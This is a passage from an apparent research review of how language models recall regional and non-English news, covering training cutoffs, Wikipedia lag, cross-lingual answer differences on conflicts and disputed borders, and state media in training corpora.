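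One example may explain part of the disagreement. The Indian sports body Kreeda Bharti dates from 1992. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked for the year repeatedly at its normal randomness setting, its answers averaged 1991.7. With the randomness turned off, it answered 1986 every time. Aggarwal and colleagues kept the randomness off throughout, so we can't tell from their results whether a wrong answer came from noise or a missing fact.

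The noise account looks stronger for large models and major languages. Piratla and colleagues warn that it may hold only for languages with enough training text, which could exclude Amharic or Sindhi.

A third explanation is that the fault lies in translation inside the model. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal layers of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, as it answered in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. The model tended to reach an answer in English first and then translate it. In 22% of its errors, the correct English answer appeared in the middle layers but was lost in translation, while in the other 78% it never formed. Adjusting the model's internal activity raised accuracy by an average of 19 points, so the model had learned at least some of the facts it was failing to produce.

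The dispute may matter less than it seems for thinly covered places, because it concerns only facts that a model has learned in at least one language. Afolabi and colleagues also asked their questions in Nigerian languages but requested the answers in English. Average accuracy changed by less than 2 points in every language, so most of the facts they asked about had probably not been learned in any language.

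### Poor countries and missing text

In TiEBe, models tended to be more accurate on pre-2023 events in countries with larger economies. The rank correlation between accuracy and GDP was 0.73, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly, while the correlation with population was only 0.15. Almeida and colleagues did not measure news coverage, and GDP is a poor stand-in for it because rich countries also have more people online. None of these studies compared similar events that received different amounts of coverage.

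Models also tend to estimate public opinion more accurately in richer countries. A Gallup survey asked about 130,000 people in 125 countries what share of their compatriots they thought would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) had four models estimate the answers for each country. Errors were larger in countries with lower GDP per person and less internet use, but the relationship was weak. Depending on the model, GDP per person accounted for 11% to 27% of the variation in error, and internet use for 8% to 24%. The models were also small or old, such as GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by 7.6 points on average when given only the country's name, and by about 5.4 when also told how many people there were willing to give the money themselves.

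In *Information Asymmetry Across Language Varieties*, Pei, Peng and colleagues (2026) built 472 questions about details that appear in the introduction of a Cantonese or Bavarian Wikipedia article but not in the introduction of its Mandarin or German counterpart. Bavaria is rich, so the Bavarian questions help separate the effects of poverty from those of missing text. From memory, six open-weight models answered between 8% and 24% of the questions correctly, according to an automatic grader. Given the Cantonese or Bavarian introduction, they answered between 60% and 89% correctly. The Mandarin or German introduction usually helped only a little.

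Most of the articles weren't about Bavarian- or Cantonese-speaking areas, and several were about Japanese footballers. The articles that did concern the local area were no harder, at least for the model that did best overall. So the models could fail these questions because they lacked a particular piece of text, even if they had learned about Bavaria. But Pei and colleagues did not test equally minor details from the German and Mandarin pages, and models might recall those just as badly.

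Supplying the text may also work less well in some languages. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) reports that five models were worse at answering questions about a passage when it wasn't in English, and that the gap tended to be wider for languages with fewer resources. The overall gap was 0.078 on the study's scale, but only about 0.016 remained after subtracting the difference between English and Portuguese. When answers got worse, they most often went from correct to incomplete. For example, a model given the Sindhi report on Kot Sarang might name the landowner but leave out the demand for a prosecution.

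## Whether models learn of regional events later

If models just learned about some countries later, they would catch up on older events. Almeida and colleagues found little sign of this. The widest gap between countries hardly shrank when they left out events from 2023 onwards. But they grouped events into periods of two or three years, which is too coarse to reveal a delay of a few months.

Lag could build up in four places:

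1. between the local report and the first English one;
2. between publication and the crawl that collects the page;
3. between the crawl and the point at which a model reliably recalls the event;
4. for chatbots with search, between publication and the page's appearance in a search index.

Researchers have measured parts of the first and third, usually for other reasons. None of the studies below tested a model on comparable events in different regions month by month, so the evidence for an inherited lag is indirect.

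### From the local paper to the English one

In the first days of COVID-19, English-language reports lagged Chinese-language ones by about a day. *Monitoring online media reports for early detection of unknown diseases* compared three systems that scan the news for outbreaks. ProMED, which relies on local experts, picked up a Chinese-language report on December 30, 2019. The other two found English-language reports on December 31, the day officials in Wuhan announced the cases. This is only one outbreak, and news of an official announcement in a large city probably travels faster than smaller local stories.

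Some of the delay can occur before local newspapers report an event. According to *Low-Cost National Media-Based Surveillance System for Public Health Events, Bangladesh*, Bangladeshi newspapers published within 24 hours of learning about an outbreak, but how long they took to learn about it could vary. The researchers had access only to papers available in Dhaka and could not measure how well these papers covered remote areas.

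In *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched 42 million articles for stories about 470 disasters and terrorist attacks in the first half of 2020. The median event had 13 articles in English, 1.5 in Spanish and none in French, though the English collection was by far the largest. They kept only articles published within seven days of an event's start, so the counts can't show whether more French stories appeared later. Their results also suggest that disasters in African countries get less coverage because those countries have smaller economies, not because of their location.

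Many local stories are never reported in another language. *Observing Trends in Automated Multilingual Media Analysis* (2016) describes a system that monitors news in 70 languages. Most groups of related articles in the system concerned national matters, and only some had an equivalent in another language. A model that depends on English would miss stories that never appear in English, rather than learn of them late.

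Developers often train models on Wikipedia, whose editors can respond to news very quickly. *How much is Wikipedia Lagging Behind News?* (Fetahu, Anand and Anand, 2015) compared the English edition with the New York Times from 2001 to 2007. Pages about events usually followed the news closely, while pages about people often appeared more than a year after the newspaper first mentioned them. According to a study the paper cites, the 2011 Tōhoku earthquake had a Japanese article within six minutes and an English one in under an hour.

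English Wikipedia also tends to be ahead of editions in the languages of South Asia and the Middle East. *Tracking Knowledge Propagation Across Wikipedia Languages* (Valentim, Comarela and colleagues, 2021) compared the order in which 309 editions created pages on each subject. English and German tended to come early, and Bengali and Persian later. In the sample used in *Robust clustering of languages across Wikipedia growth* (2017), no article appeared first in Persian. If regional events follow the same pattern, English Wikipedia does not cause models to learn of them late. But both studies cover every kind of subject, and a page about a flood in Bangladesh may well appear first in Bengali. Valentim and colleagues also found that 67% of subjects had a page in only one edition.

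### Old copies and the effective cutoff

None of these researchers measured how long a crawler takes to reach a Sindhi newspaper compared with a British one. There is better evidence about the age of the text crawlers collect.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, estimated effective cutoffs by testing which month's version of a document a model predicts best. They collected 5,000 heavily edited English Wikipedia articles and saved a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity, or how poorly it predicts a text, on the opening of every version. For a text of *n* tokens (words or pieces of words), perplexity is

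$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. A model that gave every token a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10. Cheng and colleagues averaged the results for each month, after dropping the most extreme 5%, and took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

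The RedPajama model was trained on a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but it best predicted the versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched its training data and found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. A page that a crawler saves in 2023 may be another site's copy of a 2018 Wikipedia article. Deduplication should remove such copies, but it often misses texts that differ by a few edits or only in spacing.

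The Pythia models also support this explanation. Their training corpus included three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, and they predicted the March 2020 versions best. When the developers removed the duplicates, the sharp low point in prediction error disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier, because older copies from web crawls then made up a larger share of the Wikipedia text.

Old copies of web pages probably delay a model's knowledge of new events less than its knowledge of facts that change. They can delay its knowledge of who governs Sindh, because earlier versions of the page name somebody else, but no page from 2018 gives a conflicting account of a flood in 2026. Cheng and colleagues' results for New York Times articles, which are not rewritten every month, are consistent with this. The models' perplexity on those articles began to rise in early 2020, when the models'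 web data ended, as expected from their stated cutoffs. The study did not compare languages or regions, so it doesn't show that old copies delay models' knowledge of Pakistan more than their knowledge of Germany.

### More than one cutoff

Cheng and colleagues' method requires a model's word probabilities, which companies often withhold. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) instead asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates when answer quality dropped sharply.

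Anthropic gave January 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4. The model averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. It refused nearly half the questions from the middle period, so that score may understate what the model had learned. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a stated cutoff of July 2024, but its scores fell for events from September 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suspect that the separate drops reflect different stages of training.

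Pęzik and colleagues drew all their questions from 11 American and British outlets, so a model's knowledge can decline long before its stated cutoff even for heavily covered news. To show that models learn of regional events later, a test would have to find an even earlier decline for regional news. The researchers plan versions of their test for individual countries, starting with Poland.

A model's knowledge of different facts can also date from different times. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) asked small OLMo 2 models about 18 recurring facts, in three wordings each, and checked when each answer had been correct. The answers did not clearly match any single year.

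### How thin coverage could cause a delay

*Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that recall gets worse as events approach the training cutoff. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) found that performance fell faster after September 2021 in every model tested. It suggests that corpora may contain too much text from before that date, or that more sites may have blocked crawlers after ChatGPT appeared.

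If text takes time to accumulate, thin coverage can make a model late even when reporters everywhere are equally quick. Suppose that people will eventually write *N* documents about an event, that a model needs *k* of them to recall it, and that the number in existence after time *t* is *N*(1 − e^(−t/τ)). The constant τ sets the pace: after a time τ, about 63% of the documents exist. Setting the number of documents equal to *k* gives the time at which recall begins:

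$$t=-\tau\ln\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)$$

The following numbers are invented. They assume that τ is 12 months and *k* is 1,000 documents.

| Documents eventually written (*N*) | Time until recall begins |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 4 days |
| 10,000 | about 38 days |
| 2,000 | about 8 months |
| 1,100 | about 29 months |
| 900 | never |

A model whose training text ended on June 30, 2026 would know about events in the first row up to late June, but about events in the third row only up to October 2025. An outside tester would see two effective cutoffs, even though the first reports of both kinds of event appeared equally quickly. The delay in the last row never ends, so the same mechanism also leaves the model ignorant of those events.

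The result depends heavily on τ. Coverage of a minor flood may stop within weeks, because nobody writes books about it or marks its anniversary. If τ were one month instead of twelve, recall of the event with 2,000 documents would begin after three weeks. So sparse coverage causes a long delay only if the documents also appear slowly. I know of no measurement of τ for events in Sindh or anywhere else.

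The formula also assumes that recall begins abruptly at *k*, whereas in Liu and colleagues' results the chance of recall rises gradually. It ignores crawling time, deduplication, and the difference between varied accounts and reprints. A trial two years later could bring a second burst of articles, and a developer could give recent news extra weight in training. The value of *k* may also depend on the language of the documents.

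### Learning the same fact in different languages

In *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested how easily models learn new facts in 17 languages. To make sure the facts were new, they had GPT-4o invent 100 questions and answers about a fictional future, such as how people track their health in 2048. They translated these with Google Translate and used them to fine-tune (further train) GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-8B, one language at a time. They classed ten of the languages as high-resource and seven, including Tamil, Swahili and Zulu, as low-resource.

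In high-resource languages, GPT-4o mini reached about 80% accuracy after three passes through the material and eventually exceeded 90%. In low-resource languages, it needed eight passes to reach about 80%, where its accuracy levelled off. Facts learned in one language also transferred poorly to others. After learning facts in English, the model answered 97% of the questions correctly in English but 19% in Zulu.

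If models also needed proportionally more documents in low-resource languages during pretraining, *k* in the invented example would rise from 1,000 to about 2,700, and a model would never recall an event with 2,000 documents. That assumption is very uncertain, because the experiment repeated the same 100 short items, while pretraining mixes documents about an event with billions of other pages. Poor machine translations may also have slowed learning in some languages, although Wang and colleagues translated the items back into English and judged the quality to be high.

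They also gave models conflicting answers in two languages. For example, the English answer might be that people in 2048 track their health with genetic analytics, and the Tamil answer that they use wearable monitors. They tried all 70 pairings of a high-resource with a low-resource language and asked the questions in other languages too. The models usually gave the answer from the high-resource language. When English conflicted with Turkmen, fine-tuned GPT-4o mini gave the English answer 70.2% of the time on average, and 90% of the time when asked in Danish.

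The models had seen both versions equally often, so this preference doesn't come from the disputed fact appearing more often in English. The preference could delay corrections. If Sindhi papers established that a landowner had the bank cut, a model might keep blaming high water until English outlets reported the finding too. Wang and colleagues did not test for this delay. Neither of their conflicting versions was older than the other, and the facts were not news.

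### Old answers from models that know better

A model can give an outdated answer even when it has learned the new fact. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, and Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, asked 67 models about the change in Vietnamese. When the question mentioned the reform, at least 20 models named the new province at least half the time. But when the question only gave an old address and asked for its province, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province in at most 11% of cases. Adding "as of" and a recent month and year raised the rate to 100% for six models.

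A test that asks only the plain question would therefore greatly overstate how far behind these models are, though a person who asks it still gets an outdated answer. Phan and Nguyen suggest that the old map may dominate because so much older text describes it, but they did not examine training data.

The models were also more accurate on the reform's broad changes than on its details. GPT-6 correctly placed all 29 provinces that had been merged into ones with different names, but it named the new ward for only 40% of the old wards tested, even when the question mentioned the reform. Some models returned empty answers to the ward questions, so the true figure could be higher. The accumulation formula predicts this gap if far more documents mention the provinces than the wards, but the gap could also arise simply because the wards are obscure. Phan and Nguyen did not test a similar reform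 in Britain or the United States, so their results can't show that Vietnamese news reaches models later.

Search does not entirely remove the problem, because a chatbot may find a current page and still repeat an outdated one. Phan and Nguyen gave models passages from before and after the reform. Seven small models that had not learned of it gave outdated answers 14% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 5% for five models that had, although those five also differed in size or developer.

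There is less evidence here about the delay between publication and indexing than about any other part of the lag. Suzgun and colleagues tested chatbots on same-day news, but accuracy alone isn't enough to work out how long indexing took, because a chatbot can also get answers wrong by searching badly or misreading what it finds. To measure the delay directly, a researcher could record when reports from Sindh and Bavaria go online, then search for their headlines every hour until they appear in the results.

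## How the language of a question changes the account of an event

In most experiments that change only the language of the question, the model's answers differ, sometimes by a lot. A model that took its whole account of an event from the English-language press should instead give the same account in every language.

### Death tolls in four languages

In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, how many people had died in airstrikes. They drew 50 Israeli strikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish strikes on Kurds at random from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's list of violent events. Each question named the attacker, the date and the place. They asked each question 50 times in each side's language, using Hebrew and Arabic for the Israeli strikes and Turkish and Kurdish for the Turkish strikes.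 GPT-3.5 also did the translation, and native speakers checked a sample.

The model gave lower death tolls in the attacker's language. The difference averaged 34% (plus or minus 11) between Hebrew and Arabic, and 33% (plus or minus 12) between Turkish and Kurdish. These percentages are relative to the midpoint of the two estimates. For *N* strikes, with *x* as the average death toll the model gave for a strike in each language, the difference is

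$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{x_{i,\text{Arabic}}-x_{i,\text{Hebrew}}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(x_{i,\text{Arabic}}+x_{i,\text{Hebrew}}\right)}$$

Figures of 11.7 deaths in Arabic and 8.3 in Hebrew for the same strike would therefore count as a 34% difference, although the Hebrew figure is only 29% lower.

The averages leave out answers in which GPT-3.5 denied that the strike had happened or described a different event. There were 50 such answers in Hebrew and 7 in Arabic, and 52 in Turkish and none in Kurdish. Many of the Turkish answers described 13 Turkish captives whom Kurdish militants had killed in a cave in 2021.

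The wording also differed when Steinert and Kazenwadel asked more generally what had happened in each strike. The Arabic answers mentioned dead children six times as often as the Hebrew ones, and the Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often as the Arabic ones.

The amount of text in each language doesn't explain the pattern. The death toll was lower in the attacker's language both when that language had far fewer speakers (Hebrew, compared with Arabic) and when it had far more (Turkish, compared with Kurdish).

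Steinert and Kazenwadel found that Arabic news reports of the strikes gave about the same death tolls as the Uppsala data, so newspaper figures don't explain why GPT-3.5 gave higher tolls in Arabic. Its answers were well above both sources, even in Hebrew. The researchers think the model had too little information about individual strikes and supplied numbers from deadlier, more famous ones, which differ by language, or running totals for a whole war. If they are right, news coverage influenced the answers even though the model wasn't repeating what any newspaper had reported about the strike.

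Turkish news fits the simple account better. Only one of the 50 Turkish strikes had a Turkish report with a death toll, which may be why the model so often changed the subject in Turkish.

This evidence is old, since Kazenwadel and Steinert's preprint of the study, which put the difference at 27%, dates from August 2023. A smaller test of GPT-4, with ten strikes from each conflict, found a difference in the same direction, though GPT-4 gave fewer exact numbers. Neither test included questions in English. The Uppsala data rely largely on international media, so the sample probably misses strikes that foreign reporters ignored.

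### Bengali questions asked in English

*When English Rewrites Local Knowledge* (Hasan, Naswan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on CulturalNB, a set of 717 questions about Bengali history, politics, religion, medicine, geography and art. Bilingual annotators translated every question from Bangla (Bengali) into English. The models answered first without a supporting passage and then with one that contained the answer. Only 10.9% of the questions came from news, so the test mostly covers culture and history rather than recent events.

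One question was what the weavers of Jugihat, in Bangladesh, call their distinctive handmade towel. The correct answer is "Buti gamcha", but GPT-5.4 answered "Jugihat gamcha", which is just the place name and the word for towel. Hasan and colleagues count this as a global pattern overwriting local knowledge, though it seems at least as likely to be a guess.

They used two smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini and Mistral 4 small, to judge the answers on five measures:

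- **Cross-lingual factual consistency** is the share of questions on which the Bangla and English answers make the same factual claim.
- **Language anchor bias** is the share of local or contested questions on which the English answer takes a globally dominant view and the Bangla answer doesn't.
- **Global substitution rate** covers local or contested questions that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. It is the share on which the model offers a globally familiar substitute instead of admitting that it is unsure.
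- **Institutional bias rate** is the share of answers that rest mainly on formal authority, such as governments, universities or religious bodies.
- **Epistemic perspective coverage** averages two scores: how many of the valid local perspectives an answer includes, and how closely the space it gives to the global view matches what experts consider right.

Averaging the nine models' published scores for substitution and institutional bias gives these percentages:

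| Measure and judge | Bangla, from memory | English, from memory | Bangla, with passage | English, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution, GPT judge | 32 | 66 | 32 | 75 |
| Substitution, Mistral judge | 64 | 78 | 65 | 84 |
| Institutional bias, GPT judge | 14 | 18 | 15 | 13 |
| Institutional bias, Mistral judge | 39 | 57 | 36 | 40 |

When answering from memory, every model had a higher substitution rate in English than in Bangla, whichever model judged the answers. With GPT as the judge, GPT-5.4's rate was 21% in Bangla and 43% in English. The evidence on institutional bias is weaker, because the increase in English was large with the Mistral judge but small with the GPT judge.

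The measured rate of substitution in English rose with the passages, probably because the measure counts only questions on which the judge thinks the model still lacks the knowledge. For example, a model might fail 60 of 100 questions from memory and substitute on 36 of them, a rate of 60%. If it fails only 20 with the passages and substitutes on 15, the rate rises to 75% even though the number of substitutions has fallen by more than half. The judges' instructions also list global substitution as one sign that a model lacks knowledge, which makes answers that substitute more likely to be counted in the first place.

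According to the Mistral judge, the passages cut the average gap in institutional bias between English and Bangla from 18 points to 4. According to the GPT judge, eight of the nine models then showed slightly less institutional bias in English than in Bangla, although Hasan and colleagues write in their summary that it was often slightly higher in English. The passages also raised perspective coverage in both languages, but it usually remained lower in English. If this carries over to news, giving a model the Sindhi reports on Kot Sarang would bring its English account closer to its Sindhi one without making them identical.

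The biggest weakness is the judging. A native Bangla speaker checked the answers of two models and found more substitution than either automatic judge had. But those answers were all in Bangla and from memory, so no human checked the difference between languages. The instructions for spotting a globally dominant view include the question and the model's answer, but not the correct answer. A judge could easily rate an answer as more "global" because it is in English.

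The models in CulturalNB also had instructions to answer only from a Bengali cultural context. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that naming the cultural context makes models' answers significantly more local. Someone who asks an ordinary question in English without that instruction might therefore see a larger shift than the one measured there.

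### One war in 112 languages

The largest experiment of this kind is about the war in Ukraine. For *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Maxim Chupilkin asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026 how far they agreed with 20 statements, arranged in ten pairs. In one pair, one statement was that Russia's historical ties to Crimea give it a legitimate claim to the peninsula, and the other was that Ukraine's internationally recognised borders give Ukraine one. Each model rated each statement ten times in each of 112 languages, for a total of 67,200 scores.

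Chupilkin then calculated a balance for each language:

$$\text{balance}=\text{mean agreement with pro-Russian statements}-\text{mean agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements}$$

The scale runs from −100 to 100, and a negative balance favours Ukraine. The balance was negative in all 112 languages, from −70.49 in Ukrainian to −27.31 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Swedish scored −53.87, Russian −44.97 and Mandarin −42.72.

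To compare countries, Chupilkin averaged the scores of each country's official languages. The Central African Republic leaned least towards Ukraine, at −38.25, and Mali, the Maldives, Algeria and Laos were near the same end. The scores followed political differences between countries:

| Comparison | Countries | Correlation with a more Russia-leaning score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the public with a favourable view of Russia | 35 | 0.569 |
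| Failure to support UN resolutions on the war | 183 | 0.384 |
| Aid to Ukraine relative to GDP | 41 | −0.707 |

Many countries share a language, so the 183 countries in the UN comparison don't provide 183 independent results. But when Chupilkin merged countries with identical sets of languages, all three correlations became slightly stronger. They also held when any one pair of statements was removed, and each of the three models showed the same broad pattern.

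These results count against the idea that a model carries one English account into every language, but they don't refute a weaker version. The average country score was −47.92, and the standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) was only 4.72, so the lean the languages share is about ten times as large as the usual difference between countries. That shared lean could come from English text, post-training or the facts themselves, since information about which borders other governments recognise could lead a model to favour Ukraine's claim to Crimea in any language.

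### Whether the models just understood less

The differences may also arise because models understand some languages poorly. Suppose a model that understands every statement gives the pro-Russian ones 20 out of 100 and the pro-Ukrainian ones 75, for a balance of −55. In another language it misunderstands a third of the statements on each side and gives those a noncommittal 50. Its balance would shrink to two-thirds of −55, or about −37. Because the balance favors Ukraine in every language, misunderstanding shifts it in the same direction as sympathy for Russia would.

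Confusion could even produce some of the correlations, because many of the languages with the least text are official in African and Asian countries, whose governments were often less willing than European ones to back the UN resolutions. The Central African Republic shows how much one language can change a country's score. If its score is the average of French and Sango, its two official languages, then the French score must be about −49, close to the world average. Sango alone would have put the country at the top of the Russia-leaning list.

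The paper doesn't rule out weak comprehension. It doesn't test for it, and Chupilkin's automatic check of the translations doesn't establish that they mean the same thing in every language. Leaving out some statements or countries doesn't help much either, because weak comprehension would affect all the statements. A better check would be to add statements on which models lean the other way in English. Weak comprehension should pull those scores towards zero as well, but there is no obvious reason why exposure to Russian arguments would.

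Still, confusion can't explain everything. Russian has far more text on the web than Ukrainian, yet their scores differ by 25.5 points. After Ukraine, Latvia, Lithuania, Estonia and Poland had the most pro-Ukrainian scores, though the three Baltic languages are small. The correlation was also strongest for aid, and most donors are presumably rich countries whose languages models handle well. The comprehension problem is therefore most serious for languages like Sango and for much of the African end of the ranking.

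Models are likely to perform somewhat worse outside English, even in widely used languages. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) reports that every model it tested did better in English than in any of 13 other languages, including French and Chinese, on questions unrelated to culture. After adjusting for this gap, it found that the local language gave better access to local knowledge. A researcher who compares only raw accuracy could conclude that a model's knowledge of a country comes from English, when the model has learned a good deal from the local language but expresses it less well.

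### Borders and taking sides

Territorial disputes were an early subject for this kind of test. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) introduced BorderLines, a set of questions about 251 disputed territories in the 49 languages of the countries that claim them. An early version of GPT-4 named the country that controls a territory 76.9% of the time when asked in that country's language, and 63.2% of the time when asked in the languages of rival claimants.

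The figure was 79.5% in English, but the answer key came from an English Wikipedia article, so this doesn't show that English answers were the most neutral.

The questions are also ambiguous, because asking whether a place is "a territory of" one country or another could mean asking who runs it or who has the legal right to it. Israel controls the Golan Heights, but most governments regard them as Syrian. GPT-4 answered "Israel" in both Hebrew and Arabic and mentioned Syria's claim each time. When the researchers told it to answer as a citizen of the claimant country, it still chose Israel in Hebrew but switched to Syria in Arabic.

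Such instructions changed the answers across the whole set. The relative gap between the controller's language and its rivals' languages was 21.6% with a plain prompt, 33.8% when GPT-4 answered as a citizen, and 10.2% when it answered as a UN peacekeeper. The model had evidently learned more than one answer to many of these questions, and the language of the question was only one of the cues that determined which it gave.

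Newer models also change sides with the language of the question, but less on some Middle Eastern questions than one might expect. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, about 24 political issues. The seven models that could also answer in translation were compared on seven disputes between countries with different languages. They reversed their position between the two sides' languages in 36.7% of cases (18 of 49). GPT-4o-mini, for example, supported Greece's claim to Aegean islands in Greek and Turkey's in Turkish.

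Answers to the Palestinian questions were much more stable. In English, all nine models favoured the Palestinian side in the conflict and agreed that Palestinians are oppressed. No rewording, counterargument or translation changed any model's answer about oppression. The language could have changed the position of at most one of the seven models on which side is justified. These questions are about overall judgments, whereas GPT-3.5's answers had differed so much between Hebrew and Arabic on a factual question, the death toll of a particular airstrike. A model can give the same overall judgment in two languages while giving different facts.

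All nine models also answered that the 2017 blockade of Qatar by four Arab countries was unjustified, and nothing changed their answers. But both sides in that dispute speak Arabic, so translating the question can't separate Qatari from Saudi accounts, however much they differ.

The answers about Kashmir show how easily researchers could mistake instability for an effect of language. Eight of the nine models favoured India when asked in English, and the ninth was neutral. But for eight of the nine, at least one of three English wordings produced a different answer from the others. Answers would have to differ between Hindi and Urdu more often than they do between English wordings to be good evidence of an effect of language. Alali and colleagues took a majority vote across three wordings, which helps, though three is a small number.

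Changing the language can also push different models in different directions. *The Shibboleth Effect* (Mehmetcik, 2026) had six models play countries and institutions in an invented maritime crisis based on the dispute between Greece and Turkey, with ten games in English and ten in Turkish. An automatic judge scored how threatening their statements were on a scale from 0 to 1. In Turkish, Llama 4's average rose from 0.645 to 0.765, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 0.480 to 0.185 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.870 to 0.755. These were the only statistically significant changes in twelve comparisons, after correction for the number of tests. GPT-4o's average barely moved. Each model played the same role in every game, so Llama 4 might have become harsher because it played the Greek side rather than because of how its developer trained it.

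### What a gap between languages leaves open

Researchers can't tell which of two differing answers is slanted without something outside the model to compare them with. Steinert and Kazenwadel compared GPT-3.5's answers about airstrikes with news reports and the Uppsala data, and found that the model exaggerated deaths in both Hebrew and Arabic. From the answers alone, a reader might have assumed that the Hebrew ones concealed deaths and the Arabic ones were accurate. No similar check exists for a statement about who bears responsibility for a war.

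These experiments also don't show that the English-language press caused the difference, because none of them measured how English-language outlets had covered the subjects or tested the effect of changing that coverage. Finding the cause requires examining or altering the training text, as researchers have begun to do with Chinese state-coordinated media.

The language of a question may also be a clue to who is asking. Someone asking about a Jugihat towel in English is more likely to be a foreigner, and a model trained to be helpful might choose a description that a foreigner would recognise. It could do that even if it had learned equally from Bengali and English text. If a chatbot can search the web, the language can also affect which pages it finds.

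Agreement between languages is just as hard to interpret. If a chatbot repeated the agency's account of Kot Sarang in both English and Sindhi, comparing the two answers would show no difference, even though this would be the strongest kind of inheritance.

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* reports that models often fall back on English-centred answers when they write in other languages. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) compared models' claims about eight countries with both English and local-language Wikipedia. The claims reflected significantly more of the English edition's content for five countries, and significantly more of the local edition's for none. This comparison comes closer to identifying a source because it checks the claims against actual text. But Wikipedia isn't the press, and a model's claims have more chances to match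 the English edition when that edition contains more about a country.

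## Which sources give a model its slant

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026 by Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues, is the most thorough attempt to trace a political slant back to training text. It is about governments, mostly China's, and reports six studies. One compares 37 countries and is correlational. The other five are about China, and the researchers changed a model's training text in only one of them, so only that study can show state media causing a slant.

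### The same questions in 37 countries

*Cross-National Audit*, a page on the study's companion site, covers countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, because one government could plausibly dominate the text in such a language. For each country, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet answered about 135 politically sensitive questions, once in English and once in the local language. A judge model compared the two answers in translation, in random order, and picked the one more favorable to the leader or institution in question. A score of 50% would mean that the language made no difference.

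According to *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary of the research, Claude 3 Sonnet's local-language answer was the more favourable one 75% of the time in the countries with the tightest media control and 54% of the time in those with the freest press.

All four models are now obsolete, so the team repeated the audit on newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Messing, one of the researchers, reports that answers in the local language favoured the government more in countries with less press freedom. The correlation was −0.89, on a scale where −1 is a perfect negative correlation, which is very strong for a comparison between countries.

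The 70% rule excludes the Arab countries because they share Arabic. It would allow Israel, Ethiopia and Sri Lanka, whose main languages have few speakers elsewhere. But Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* uses Turkmenistan and Vietnam as its examples of controlled media, and both lie outside South Asia, Africa and the Middle East. The method also wouldn't work well in Arabic, because a model's answer about Qatar could draw on outlets from Qatar, Saudi Arabia or Egypt, countries whose governments have often been at odds.

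The scores are also relative to English. If the Vietnamese answers are more favorable to Vietnam's government than the English ones, Vietnamese text may be too favorable to the government, or English text may be unusually critical of it. The English-language press presumably writes more critically about authoritarian governments than about Norway's, which would produce the same slope. The audit can't separate the effect of Vietnamese-language state media from that of the English-language press.

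As with the statements about Ukraine, weak comprehension could also produce the slope, because a muddled answer in Turkmen would leave out the criticism that a clear English one contains. The Chinese studies suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Models handle Chinese well and still show the gap, and the gap is wider in larger models, whose better comprehension should narrow it.

In the new audit, the team also dropped every question that a model refused in either language, which the original study had not done. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. Developers often train models to refuse, so leaving out refusals makes the audit a better test of what models learned from text, though its results are then less representative of what users see.

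### Copies of state news in the training data

Waight and colleagues assembled two collections of state news to find out whether it reaches training corpora. Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses* reports that one contained 530,694 newspaper articles traced to government scripts and the other 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app linked to the Communist Party. The researchers then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl, for five-word sequences that also appeared in these articles.

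About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*. The rest had spread through reposts and ordinary web pages. Li and colleagues identified state media by web address, so their counts for Arabic, Hausa and other languages would have missed such copies. They found that 0.2% of Mandarin pages came from state outlets, which is also about 12% of 1.64%. The two studies used different corpora and definitions, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that a count by address could be several times too low where outlets republish government text as freely as in China.

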